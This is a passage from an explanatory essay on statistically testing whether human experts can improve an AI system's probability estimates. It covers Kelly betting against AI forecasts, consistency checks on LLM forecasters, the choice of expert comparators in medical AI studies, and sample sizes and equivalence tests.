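The other danger is to test many people and report only the best result. If ten experts with no special knowledge each start with $1 and bet independently, the chance that at least one of them reaches $20 can be as high as 40%. The testers can avoid this by naming one expert in advance or by pooling the money. If the ten experts pooled their money, they would start with $10 and need to reach $200.

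### Choosing the stakes

If the expert believes that the probability is h, her capital will grow fastest in the long run if she sets

λ = (h − p) / (p(1 − p)).

The physicist John Kelly argued for this kind of stake in 1956. Because successive bets multiply a bettor's capital, he reasoned, she should maximize its expected logarithm. This stake multiplies her capital by h/p if the event happens and by (1 − h)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. Together, many bets multiply her capital by the probability she gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, divided by the probability the AI gave to it. Statisticians call this factor a *likelihood ratio*.

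Testers can also use the formula without anyone placing bets. If a hospital recorded its doctors' probabilities before the outcomes, testers can compute how much money each doctor would have made by betting against the AI.

But an expert who overestimates her advantage over the AI can lose money even if she knows which way it is wrong. Suppose the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%. If she believes the chance is 80% and bets accordingly, her capital will typically shrink by about 8% per bet. In this case, she loses in the long run if she thinks her advantage is more than about twice its actual size. The same limit applied to corrections of the AI's estimates.

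The overconfident planning officer's estimates added information to the AI's, but if she had bet on them directly over the 90 applications, her money would have fallen by a factor of about 17 million. Someone who bet on the true approval rate for each combination of her estimate and the AI's would have multiplied the same starting money by 27. So the testers should decide beforehand how to shrink an expert's probabilities, perhaps using older cases. They can also divide the expert's starting money among several staking rules and count the total.

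Testers should not pay experts in proportion to their final capital. An expert paid this way would maximize her average payout by staking everything whenever she had any advantage, and she would almost certainly go broke. If her pay instead depends on the logarithm of her final capital, she does best by betting according to the probability she actually believes.

### How fast the evidence builds up

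Suppose the AI's price is 50% and the expert knows that the true chance is 60%. With the best stake, she multiplies her capital by 1.2 when she wins and by 0.8 when she loses. The expected growth in the logarithm is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per bet. Reaching 20 times the stake takes a total growth of ln 20, or about 3.0, so she needs about 150 bets.

| True chance when the price is 50% | Bets needed to reach 20 times the stake |
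|---|---|
| 70% | 36 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 51% | 15,000 |

Halving the error roughly quadruples the number of bets she needs. These figures are typical, but the actual number depends heavily on luck. If the true chance is 60%, she would reach the target within 150 bets a little more than six times out of ten, and within 300 bets about nine times out of ten.

The station manager's advantage was larger, so she would need only about 30 flights. Over the 20 flights in the example, she would have multiplied her money by 7.7. Shafer would find that result interesting, but it is too small to reject efficiency at the 5% level.

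Betting against an AI produces evidence fastest when the AI is confident and wrong. In the Go games where KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 99% shortly before losing its ring of stones, a single bet on its opponent at those odds could have paid up to 100 times the stake.

### Comparing two forecasters

The results of a few bets can easily mislead. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists the probabilities that several forecasters gave the Washington Nationals in the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series. Suppose we treat FiveThirtyEight's forecasts as prices, and two bettors with $100 each bet against them using Kelly's stakes. A bettor who used the Las Vegas odds would have finished with $109. An imaginary Nationals fan, who gave the team at least a 60% chance in every game, would have more than tripled his money in two games, fallen to $62 after five,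 and finished with $132.

Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with the Vegas odds on 25,165 major-league baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They used Ville's inequality to build a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, updated after each game, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average difference in Brier score up to that point. After about 10,000 games, the intervals showed that the Vegas odds had been more accurate on average. The method doesn't assume that the games are independent or that either forecaster's skill stays the same.

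An ordinary betting test uses a very strict hypothesis, that the price was right every time. An AI could fail because of one bad month, even if its developer has since fixed the problem. Choe and Ramdas test the weaker hypothesis that one forecaster has been no better than the other on average so far. Rejecting it requires better average performance over the whole period.

The method compares the accuracy of two forecasters. To use it to test efficiency, testers would need to treat the AI's original estimates as one forecaster and the expert's edited versions as the other.

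### An AI that no program can exploit

A betting test pits the AI against only those bettors who take part. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a reasoner that can withstand every bettor of a certain kind. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as a claim about what a long computation will output, and revises them each day while a slower process proves more theorems. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true.

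A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while the possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents after someone has proved it. A trader who buys one share a day can lose only what she spent before the proof, and after it she gains 50 cents a day forever.

The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can work out its trades for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner exists and give an algorithm for building one.

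This is an idealized but fully specified definition of efficiency. The comparison group is every efficient trading program, the domain is every statement in a formal language, and the evidence is whatever has been settled by proof so far.

One of their theorems closely resembles the condition E[(Y − p)·g] = 0. If a program selects an endless series of statements by giving each a weight between 0 and 1, using only the prices so far, then the weighted average of the reasoner's errors keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. If that average converges, its limit is zero.

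A reasoner's average error may never settle, though. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on. The statements in each group are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can compute in time. A sensible reasoner assigns each statement a probability of 50%, but it will look badly biased after any long group. The ten ferries in the storm raise the same problem. The average error does shrink to zero if the reasoner always learns whether the earlier statements were true before assigning a probability to the next one.

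Nobody can test an AI against this criterion directly, because its guarantees hold only in the long run. A trader may win a lot of money before then, provided her winnings eventually stop growing. So a person who multiplies her money by 20 has evidence that the AI's prices were wrong, but has not shown that the AI violates the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

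The algorithm shows how a system could do without the outside traders who correct share prices. It works out what various traders would do at different prices and sets its prices accordingly. This works only if traders change their orders smoothly as prices change. Otherwise a statement such as "my price is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders would buy it at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50, when it is false. A public forecast can have the same problem if people react to it, for example when customers read that their bank is likely to fail.

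### Bets that need no outcome

When an AI's probabilities contradict each other, as GPT-5.1's often did, a bettor can make money whatever happens, which traders call *arbitrage*. If an AI gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election, the bettor can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, where each ticket pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

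In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using such contradictions to evaluate AI systems whose answers people can't check. They found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 gave contradictory answers even to simple questions about an event and its opposite. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues extended the idea to ten kinds of check. They measured each contradiction by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker that starts from the AI's probabilities and adjusts its prices by a standard rule.

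For an event and its opposite, with probabilities a and b, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The profit is zero if a + b = 1 and about one cent if the AI says 50% and 60%. Language models give slightly different answers each time, so Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed only if the profit was at least one cent. An error of the same size gives a larger profit near 0% or 100%. For example, answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but the profit is nearly six times as large.

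The researchers tested eight language models from 2024 on questions from forecasting sites and questions generated from news articles. The table gives results for four of the checks. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time. The correlations are across all the forecasters that did better than answering 50% to every question, and a positive number means less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

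| Check | o1-mini's failures (sites, news) | Correlation with Brier score (sites, news) |
|---|---|---|
| A and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

The last check correlated most strongly with accuracy. A forecaster probably needs a fairly coherent picture of events to get conditional probabilities right, whereas making two opposite answers add up to 100% takes only arithmetic. However, the correlations come from a small set of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

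A consistent AI can still forecast badly. One that answers 50% to every question passes the first two checks, but its answers are uninformative. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that prompted GPT-4o-mini with related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. The adjustment reduced the contradictions it targeted but didn't reliably improve the model's accuracy or its results on other checks. So an AI that fails these tests is inefficient relative to anyone who notices the contradiction, but passing them is weak evidence of efficiency, especially if the developer trained the AI to pass.

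The checks are most useful for questions that won't resolve for years. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on events up to 2028, and testers could score them immediately. People can also look for contradictions between two AI systems. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared two commercial forecasters on whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's forecast was 7% and Preseen's was 8.8%. If both systems interpreted the question the same way, anyone can tell before 2040 that at least one forecast is wrong.

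### Why real money can hide an error

If those two companies traded at their own forecasts, a bettor could buy a ticket from FutureSearch for 7 cents and sell one to Preseen for 8.8 cents, for a certain profit of 1.8 cents. But if both sides wanted security for the full amount, she would have to tie up 98.2 cents until 2040 to get $1 back. That return, about 0.13% a year, is too low to attract bettors, so the two forecasts would remain inconsistent.

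Fees have a similar effect. If an AI sells tickets worth 73 cents on average for 70 cents, a fee of 3 cents a ticket eliminates the profit. A limit on stakes can also discourage betting, because an expert won't spend a day studying a question on which she can win only $5.

Many real markets are also *thin*, meaning few people trade in them, so even a modest order moves the price. Half of the Kalshi markets that Lee and colleagues studied had a total trading volume under about $35,000, so a trader who found a large error in one of them could not have bet a million dollars on it.

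A lack of profits in a real market is poor evidence that its prices are efficient. To test an AI's estimates, testers should let experts bet play money at the AI's exact price, with no fees, and pay them according to their results.

### The Kalshi returns of 2026

Real profits have the opposite problem, because people hear more about winners than losers. According to a September 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, one of the developers behind Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. FutureSearch was using its AI to bet on questions where it thought the market was wrong, and its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June.

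The Preseen developer multiplied his money by about 55,000. If we had picked him out beforehand, Ville's inequality would put the chance of doing this by luck at fair prices at no more than about 1 in 55,000. But he became known because he won. If a million people each started with $35 and bet as boldly as possible at fair prices, about 18 of them could reach $1.94 million by luck. Most traders are more cautious, so the real number would probably be much lower. If he had lost money in other accounts first, his starting stake should include those losses.

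There are good reasons to think skill played a large part. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, and with full reinvestment a trader who found 50-cent tickets worth 60 cents would need only about 540 successive bets to multiply his money 55,000 times. In practice, thin markets would have slowed this growth as the capital increased. In July, Astral Codex Ten asked the developer whether he could do it again over the next seven months. He said he could not, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. This is roughly what we would expect if he had been exploiting real errors in the prices. A cleaner test would start from $1 on a date announced in advance and count every bet after it.

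FutureSearch's 6% gain is very weak evidence of trading skill by itself. A trader who bets at fair prices can have up to a 94% chance of reaching a 6% gain at some point. However, if a fund risks only a small part of its capital on each bet, its trading records may provide much better evidence than its total return.

Even if both companies' profits came entirely from skill, they would show that Kalshi's prices were wrong, not that the AI systems are efficient. Suppose the market price is 50 cents, the AI's estimate is 60%, and the true chance is 70%. The AI buys tickets and makes an average of 20 cents on each. Its estimate is still 10 points too low, and anyone who knows this could make 10 cents a ticket on average by buying from it at 60 cents.

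An AI can also beat the traders on one subject and lose to them on another. In Lee and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score 29% lower than the market's on sports but 61% higher on financial questions. It might have made money betting against the sports traders, but its financial forecasts were clearly not efficient relative to the traders. To test Preseen's AI this way, the company would have to publish the AI's probabilities and let others trade against them.

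## Choosing the human comparator

An AI's estimates may be efficient relative to nurses but not surgeons, or relative to a surgeon working alone but not one with a computer. The claim a test can support therefore depends on its *comparator*, meaning the people the AI is compared with and the information, tools, time and incentives they get.

| Comparator | What testers can claim if the AI passes |
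|---|---|
| A typical practitioner | Ordinary staff can't improve the AI's estimates |
| The best individual | The most skilled person available can't either |
| The average or median of a panel | Polling many experts doesn't help |
| A team that discusses each case | Sending cases to a committee doesn't help |
| A market | Traders with money at stake can't improve the estimates |
| An expert with software and other AI systems | People can't improve the estimates even with the tools they would use at work |

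Whether an AI system outperforms human experts can depend on the seniority of the people tested. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence versus 263 pediatric clinicians for childhood exanthems*, 107 residents and 156 specialists diagnosed childhood rashes. The median resident scored 41 out of 61 and the median specialist 46. Microsoft's Copilot scored 44, which beat the typical resident but not the typical specialist. ChatGPT scored 53 and beat both.

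*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 50 difficult scans. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. About two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), by the same group, reported that a newer model had scored 51%, above the trainees' average but far below the radiologists'.

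Even the first half of that verdict is doubtful. The original report also gives the trainees' accuracy by type of scan as 57%, 58% and 53%, which can't average to 45%. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 56%, which Gemini 3.0 Pro did not reach.

### Why a panel can beat all its members

The 83% is the average of four radiologists' individual scores. They could have scored much higher if they had pooled their answers.

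Suppose an AI and 12 growers forecast how many tonnes of apples each orchard will yield. The AI's mean squared error is 4 and each grower's is 36. If all the errors are independent and average zero, the growers' overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, and the average of their 12 forecasts has a mean squared error of 36/12, or 3.

| Forecast | Mean squared error alone | Mean squared error in the best combination with the AI |
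|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | – |
| One grower | 36 | 3.6 |
| Average of 12 growers | 3 | 1.7 |

The AI is far more accurate than any grower but less accurate than the panel. With 30 orchards, a regression would detect a single grower's contribution only about 40% of the time, but would almost always detect the panel's. The same AI could therefore easily pass a test against individual growers and fail one against the panel.

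Strictly speaking, this AI was never efficient relative to the individual growers. If its residual is uncorrelated with every grower's forecast, it is also uncorrelated with the average of those forecasts. Testing against the panel reveals a weakness that was too small to detect in a test against one grower. But a discussion can add more than an average does, because one grower may know which trees flowered early and another which nights had frost, and the damage depends on both.

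Small choices about the panel can reverse the result. If the growers' errors follow a bell curve, the median of the 12 forecasts has a mean squared error of about 4.2, slightly worse than the AI's. If the growers all read the same crop report and each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of about 11, and adding growers cannot bring it below 9.

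*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, with physicians on an online platform, using more than 2,000 written cases. Four of the five LLMs did better than the average physician.

| Who made the list of diagnoses | Cases where the list missed the correct one |
|---|---|
| One physician | 49% |
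| One LLM | 34% to 54%, depending on the model |
| Five physicians, with their lists combined | 22% |

All five LLMs did worse than the panel. An ensemble of the five outperformed 85% of the physicians, but adding one physician's answers still improved it, so even the ensemble was not efficient relative to ordinary physicians. These were older models, and a current one might miss far fewer diagnoses.

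A second opinion may close most of the accuracy gap between human experts and an AI system. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that physicians were right on 73% of the 30 questions that one physician answered and 92% of the 60 that two answered, with disagreements settled by a ruling. The LLMs as a group were right on 94% of all 90. The samples are small and the two sets of questions differed, so the gain from the second physician is uncertain.

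In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare an AI with one physician or with a whole hospital team. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or an AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Their system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly. On the 56 most recent cases, 21 physicians averaged 20%.

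All 21 were generalists, who might normally refer such patients to a specialist. The physicians in *First, do NOHARM* were generalists too, and its cases came from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Both comparisons are useful for a remote clinic with no specialist to call, but a large hospital can learn little from them about whether its own experts could correct the AI.

### Picking the best expert

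A hospital may want to know whether its best doctor can improve on an AI. But the expert who does best on one set of cases is usually lucky as well as skilled.

Suppose 50 experts answer 100 questions, each with a 70% chance of getting any question right. The top scorer will typically get about 80. On the next 100 questions she will get about 70, like everyone else. An AI that is right 75% of the time would seem to lose to her on the first set and beat her on the second. If the experts' real skill instead varies as much as their luck, she will keep about half of her lead over the average on the second set.

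Testers should use one set of cases to choose the expert and a different set to test her, whether she is answering the questions herself or predicting the AI's errors.

The best physician in Nori and colleagues' study was right 41% of the time. If all 21 physicians had a true accuracy of 20% and each had completed 36 cases, the average number, luck alone would have raised the best score to about 33%. So her 41% probably overstates her skill, although some of her lead was probably real. The overstatement hardly matters in this study, because GPT-4o, an older model without any special system around it, scored 49% on the full set of cases.

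Choosing experts by their past results requires many cases from each. Zöller and colleagues gave all physicians the same weight because many had diagnosed only one or a few cases. Job titles are easier to check but are not always a good guide to performance. Specialists clearly beat residents at diagnosing rashes, but senior doctors and doctors in training performed similarly on Zöller and colleagues' platform.

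### The same evidence on both sides

*Information parity* means that the AI and the experts it is compared with have the same evidence about each case. If the experts lack evidence the AI has, they will miss errors they could otherwise have caught, and the AI will look more efficient than it is. If they have extra evidence, they may correct errors that no reasoning from the AI's inputs could have avoided, and the AI's reasoning will look worse than it is.

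Access to earlier images could matter in breast screening, because a reader who has a woman's previous mammogram can check whether a shadow is new, though at a first screen nobody has an earlier image. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared an AI from Google with the first human reader on 115,973 British women.

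| | First screens | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled by the AI | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Women recalled by the first reader | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| Cancers caught by the AI, per 1,000 women | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Cancers caught by the first reader, per 1,000 women | 9.2 | 7.3 |

(The figures for later screens follow from the reported totals. The cancers include those that came to light up to 39 months after the screen.)

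On first screens, the AI was the better reader because it recalled far fewer women and caught about as many cancers or more. On later screens, it caught more cancers but also recalled more women, so whether it was better depends on how a clinic weighs missed cancers against false alarms. A likely reason for the difference is that earlier images are available on later screens, but women at their first screen also tend to be younger, so age may also contribute.

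*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that earlier images matter. In this study, AI replaced the second reader, and pairs of readers settled disputed cases from two of the same screening centres. When earlier images existed, the readers said the images had changed their decision 60% of the time.

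### Should private information count?

Suppose a doctor improves an AI's estimates only because she spoke to the patients. One could argue that this shouldn't count against the AI's efficiency, just as an executive's private knowledge of a merger doesn't count against the efficiency of share prices, because almost any system would fail against people with enough inside knowledge. But a hospital that ignored her contribution might stop paying her to talk to patients, and its estimates would then get worse.

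Testers can avoid this dispute by running the test both ways and reporting both results. For example, they could do this for an AI that predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital.

| Estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 10.0 |
| AI, corrected by nurses who saw only its inputs | 9.9 |
| AI, corrected by nurses who also spoke to the patients | 7.0 |

The first correction is too small to matter, so the AI's reasoning may well be efficient given its inputs. The nurses removed 30% of the error, so the deployed system can clearly be improved. The model's developer cares mostly about the second row, and the hospital cares mostly about the third.

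Another arm, in which the nurses write down what the patients told them and the AI reads these notes, would help the hospital decide what to do. If the AI's error also falls to about 7, the hospital would need someone to collect the information, but not to correct the estimates. If the error stays near 10, the nurses are better than the AI at interpreting what patients say.

Information and skill are not always easy to separate, since a radiologist's experience consists largely of scans she has seen. It seems reasonable to treat facts about the particular case as private information and general knowledge as skill. An AI that doesn't know that old scars can look like tumours would then lack skill rather than private information.

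### Time, tools and incentives

Experts who have to hurry will miss errors, which makes the AI look more efficient. Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians averaged 12 minutes per case. Giving experts plenty of time makes the AI look less efficient. If an expert needs three days per case to find the AI's errors, the AI isn't efficient relative to her, but correcting it may not be worth her time.

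A ban on tools also favours the AI. The physicians in that study could not use search engines, online textbooks or language models, all of which many doctors have at work. Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban search, because the physicians could have found the published cases and their answers. Testers can safely allow search if they use unpublished cases or cases whose outcome nobody knows yet.

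People with nothing at stake may not look hard for errors, so weak incentives are likely to favour the AI as well. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on breast imaging, cites a review in which AI beat radiologists in reader studies, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.81 on standard mammograms. AI performed only about as well as radiologists had in real screening. Responsibility for real patients may have made the radiologists more careful, but the difference could also arise because reader studies tend to include far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

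Strong incentives can also distort the result. If only the most accurate expert wins a prize, contestants have a reason to exaggerate their corrections to stand out, and their knowledge will look less useful than it is.

### Practice with the task and with the AI

Experts can fail to show all they know when a task is unfamiliar, which favours the AI. Zöller and colleagues asked each LLM for five diagnoses but let physicians submit as few as one. Some physicians may have considered the right diagnosis as a second possibility without listing it. In Nori and colleagues' study, physicians had to type questions to a language model that held the patient's file instead of examining a patient. Testers can reduce this bias by giving experts practice cases that don't count towards the score.

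The format can also be unfair to the AI. The first version of RadLE required a single diagnosis with no mention of uncertainty. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the second version lets a model rate its confidence and answer "I don't know". An AI that looked overconfident in the first format might be much better at flagging its doubtful answers in the second.

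Knowing an AI's past errors can matter more than general expertise. Kellin Pelrine could beat KataGo only after studying games it had lost. Experts who have never seen an AI's output can't know its typical errors, so the AI will look more efficient if they are tested on their first day with it than after a year of use.

Warren and colleagues' readers had to judge when to trust the AI. The reported rates imply that they overruled recalls for about 3,900 women without cancer and about 117 women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months. The AI had flagged 93 of those 117 women. The readers had some reason to distrust it, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check. But most of these cancers were found long after the screen, so a reader who wrongly overrules the AI in a clinic may not find out for years.

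Before the test begins, testers can give experts experience with the AI by showing them old estimates from the same version, along with the outcomes.

### What published comparisons use

Some evaluations have no human comparator. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) says that a surprising number of benchmarks claim to measure human-like performance without collecting any human data. It also found that people often disagree with the official answers. On one dark humour benchmark, people agreed with the official answers only 73% of the time, so an AI that scores 95% there isn't answering as people do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) also criticises the lack of human reference scores.

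Medical studies more often include a human comparator, but seldom the strongest one. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies. Eight compared the AI only with the accepted correct answer, five with specialists, three with nurses or non-specialist physicians, two with standard care and two with expert panels. In mammography, a large meta-analysis concluded that AI can equal a single radiologist. However, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* notes that many European programmes have two readers check each image, which is a harder standard to meet.

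*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. If there was no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why. A report of an efficiency test should also say how the testers chose the experts, what the experts and the AI each knew about the cases, and how much of the AI's earlier work the experts had seen.

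### Should the experts have AI help?

Researchers disagree about whether to let the human comparator use AI. According to *UpBench* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson argued in a 2025 position paper for *centaur evaluations*, in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) concludes that the need for AI that works with people outweighs the difficulty of changing how researchers evaluate it. *First, do NOHARM* puts the share of American physicians who use language models at 66%, so a test that bans these models reflects working conditions that are becoming rare.

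Nori and colleagues banned language models because they wanted to measure the physicians' own diagnostic ability. If a doctor copies her corrections from a newer model, the test shows only that the older AI is inefficient relative to that model.

It is reasonable either to allow the human experts AI help or to exclude it, because the two tests support different claims. Allowing it tests whether people still contribute anything when they have the best tools, while excluding it tests their unaided judgement. But a test with AI help needs an extra arm that uses the tools without the person. Suppose an AI has a mean squared error of 10. Combining it with a second AI lowers this to 8, and adding an expert who uses both lowers it to 7.9. Without the middle result, testers would credit the expert with an improvement of 2.1 when she contributed only 0.1.

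Ordinary software raises the same issue. The AI that forecast road repairs may be efficient relative to the foreman alone, but is clearly inefficient relative to the foreman with a statistician to analyse his ratings. Anyone claiming that the AI is efficient has to specify which comparator they mean.

People may also use AI help badly, which makes an assisted expert a weaker comparator than she could be. In the NOHARM study, access to GPT-5.4 improved physicians' treatment plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. They had often left out valuable suggestions from the AI. With those suggestions included, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' plans and the AI's, so the physicians must have thought of some useful steps that the AI had missed. This estimate is optimistic about what physicians could achieve in practice, because they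 would have to recognise which of the AI's suggestions were valuable.

The choice of tasks can also determine the result in advance. *CentaurEval* (2025) tests people and AI together on programming problems that its designers made too hard for current language models alone and too time-consuming for people alone. If a person working with AI beats the AI alone on these problems, that shows people can contribute to such work, but it is little evidence of how often people's help is needed in ordinary programming.

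## How many cases a test needs, and which ones

If a test has too few cases, experts who can predict an AI's errors may still fail to demonstrate that ability. Even a test with thousands of cases can miss the most important errors if the testers sampled the wrong cases.

### Detecting skill at predicting direction

Suppose an AI reports medians, so an expert who knows nothing about its errors will guess their direction correctly half the time. The testers will credit her with skill only if luck would produce a hit rate as high as hers at most 5% of the time. The *power* of the test is its chance of detecting a skill that she really has. If her true hit rate is a, a power of 80% requires about

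n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a))) / (a − 0.5)]²

cases. The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% power.

| True hit rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 37 |
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,860 |

Halving her advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, as it did with bets. The test can use only the cases on which she has a view. If she has a view on one case in ten, the testers will need about 1,500 cases in total to detect a 60% hit rate.

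If the AI reports probabilities, the testers average s·(Y − p) instead. Detecting an average error of 10 percentage points still takes about 150 cases when the estimates are near 50%, but fewer when they are near 0% or 100%, because outcomes vary less. For example, about 70 cases are enough if the AI says 90% and the true chance is 80%.

### Detecting a better Brier score

Suppose an expert's edits lower the Brier score by 0.01 on average, and the improvement varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.1. After n cases, the average improvement has a standard error of 0.1/√n. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can also detect edits that make the score worse, 80% power requires the true improvement to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Therefore

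n = (2.80 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 780.

A standard deviation of 0.1 is realistic if the edits are typically about 10 percentage points. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) show in *Foresight Arena* that if an event has a true chance c, the difference between the squared errors of two forecasts p and q has a variance of 4c(1 − c)(p − q)². When c is near 50%, the standard deviation is almost equal to the gap between the forecasts, so larger disagreements add noise. With a typical gap of 15 points, detecting an improvement of 0.01 takes about 1,390 questions, even in a one-sided test.

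Luck can easily decide a short forecasting contest. Suppose every event has a 50% chance, and one forecaster knows this while another is always 10 percentage points off. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that the worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

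An expert who correctly moves every estimate by 10 points lowers the Brier score by 0.01. Detecting this improvement takes about 620 cases in a one-sided test, four times as many as detecting the direction of the same errors. It takes more cases because an edit of g improves the Brier score by 2g·(Y − p) − g², and if the edits are the right size, subtracting g² halves the average improvement without reducing the noise. So testers should use the direction test to find out whether errors are predictable, and the Brier score to measure how much correcting them helps.

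The AI and the expert should judge the same cases, so that testers can subtract one score from the other case by case. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports a Brier score of 0.096 for superforecasters (95% interval 0.076 to 0.116) and 0.121 for the public (0.101 to 0.141). The intervals overlap, but the difference is significant (p < 0.001) because both groups answered the same 200 questions. Hard questions raised both scores, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation.

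A language model's answers also vary from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests running each model several times on each question and averaging the scores. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, using ten runs instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Testers should average the scores rather than the forecasts, because averaging ten forecasts effectively creates a different AI, usually a more accurate one.

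### When a test finds nothing

If a test finds no significant skill, the experts may be unable to predict the AI's errors, or the test may have been too small. With 40 cases, the direction test would miss an expert with a true hit rate of 60% about two times in three. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that reporting such results as "no difference" is one of the most common misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

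The quarterly comparisons between bots and professional forecasters in *AI forecasting in 2026* show how a gap that isn't statistically significant could be mistaken for evidence that the bots had caught up. In the last quarter of 2024, the bots trailed by 8.9 points on the tournament's scale, with a 95% interval from 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead (p = 0.079). But they had trailed by 11.3 points the quarter before and trailed by 17.7 the quarter after, and both of those gaps were significant.

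The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) calls several AI systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters in accuracy. The supporting p-values range from 0.14 to 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but this doesn't show that any remaining difference is small.

Testers can use an *equivalence test* to show that any gain from experts correcting an AI would be too small to matter, but no test can prove that the gain would be exactly zero.

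1. Before the test, they fix an *equivalence margin*, the smallest gain that would make the expert's help worth having.
2. They average s·(Y − p) over the cases on which she has a view, and compute a 90% confidence interval for the average.
3. They convert this into an interval for her best possible gain, which is r² if the true average is r.
4. The AI passes if the whole interval for the best gain lies below the margin.

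Testers use the best gain rather than her actual gain because her corrections may be too large. If she gives the sizes of her corrections as well as their directions, testers can average g·(Y − p), divide by the root mean square of g, and use the result as r.

A 90% interval is correct because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One test rules out that her answers are right often enough to be useful, and the other rules out that they are wrong so often that people could benefit from reversing them.

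Suppose an insurer uses an AI to estimate the chance that each claim will end in a dispute. The insurer decides that its claims handlers' corrections are worth having only if they can lower the Brier score by at least 0.0025. The standard deviation of s·(Y − p) is 0.4, which is about right for estimates near 20%. The table shows four possible results.

| Claims | Average of s·(Y − p) | 90% interval | Handlers' best gain | Verdict |
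|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | +0.01 | −0.006 to 0.026 | 0 to 0.0007 | Passes |
| 100 | +0.01 | −0.056 to 0.076 | 0 to 0.0058 | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | +0.02 | 0.013 to 0.027 | 0.0002 to 0.0007 | Passes |
| 1,600 | +0.08 | 0.064 to 0.096 | 0.0040 to 0.0093 | Fails |

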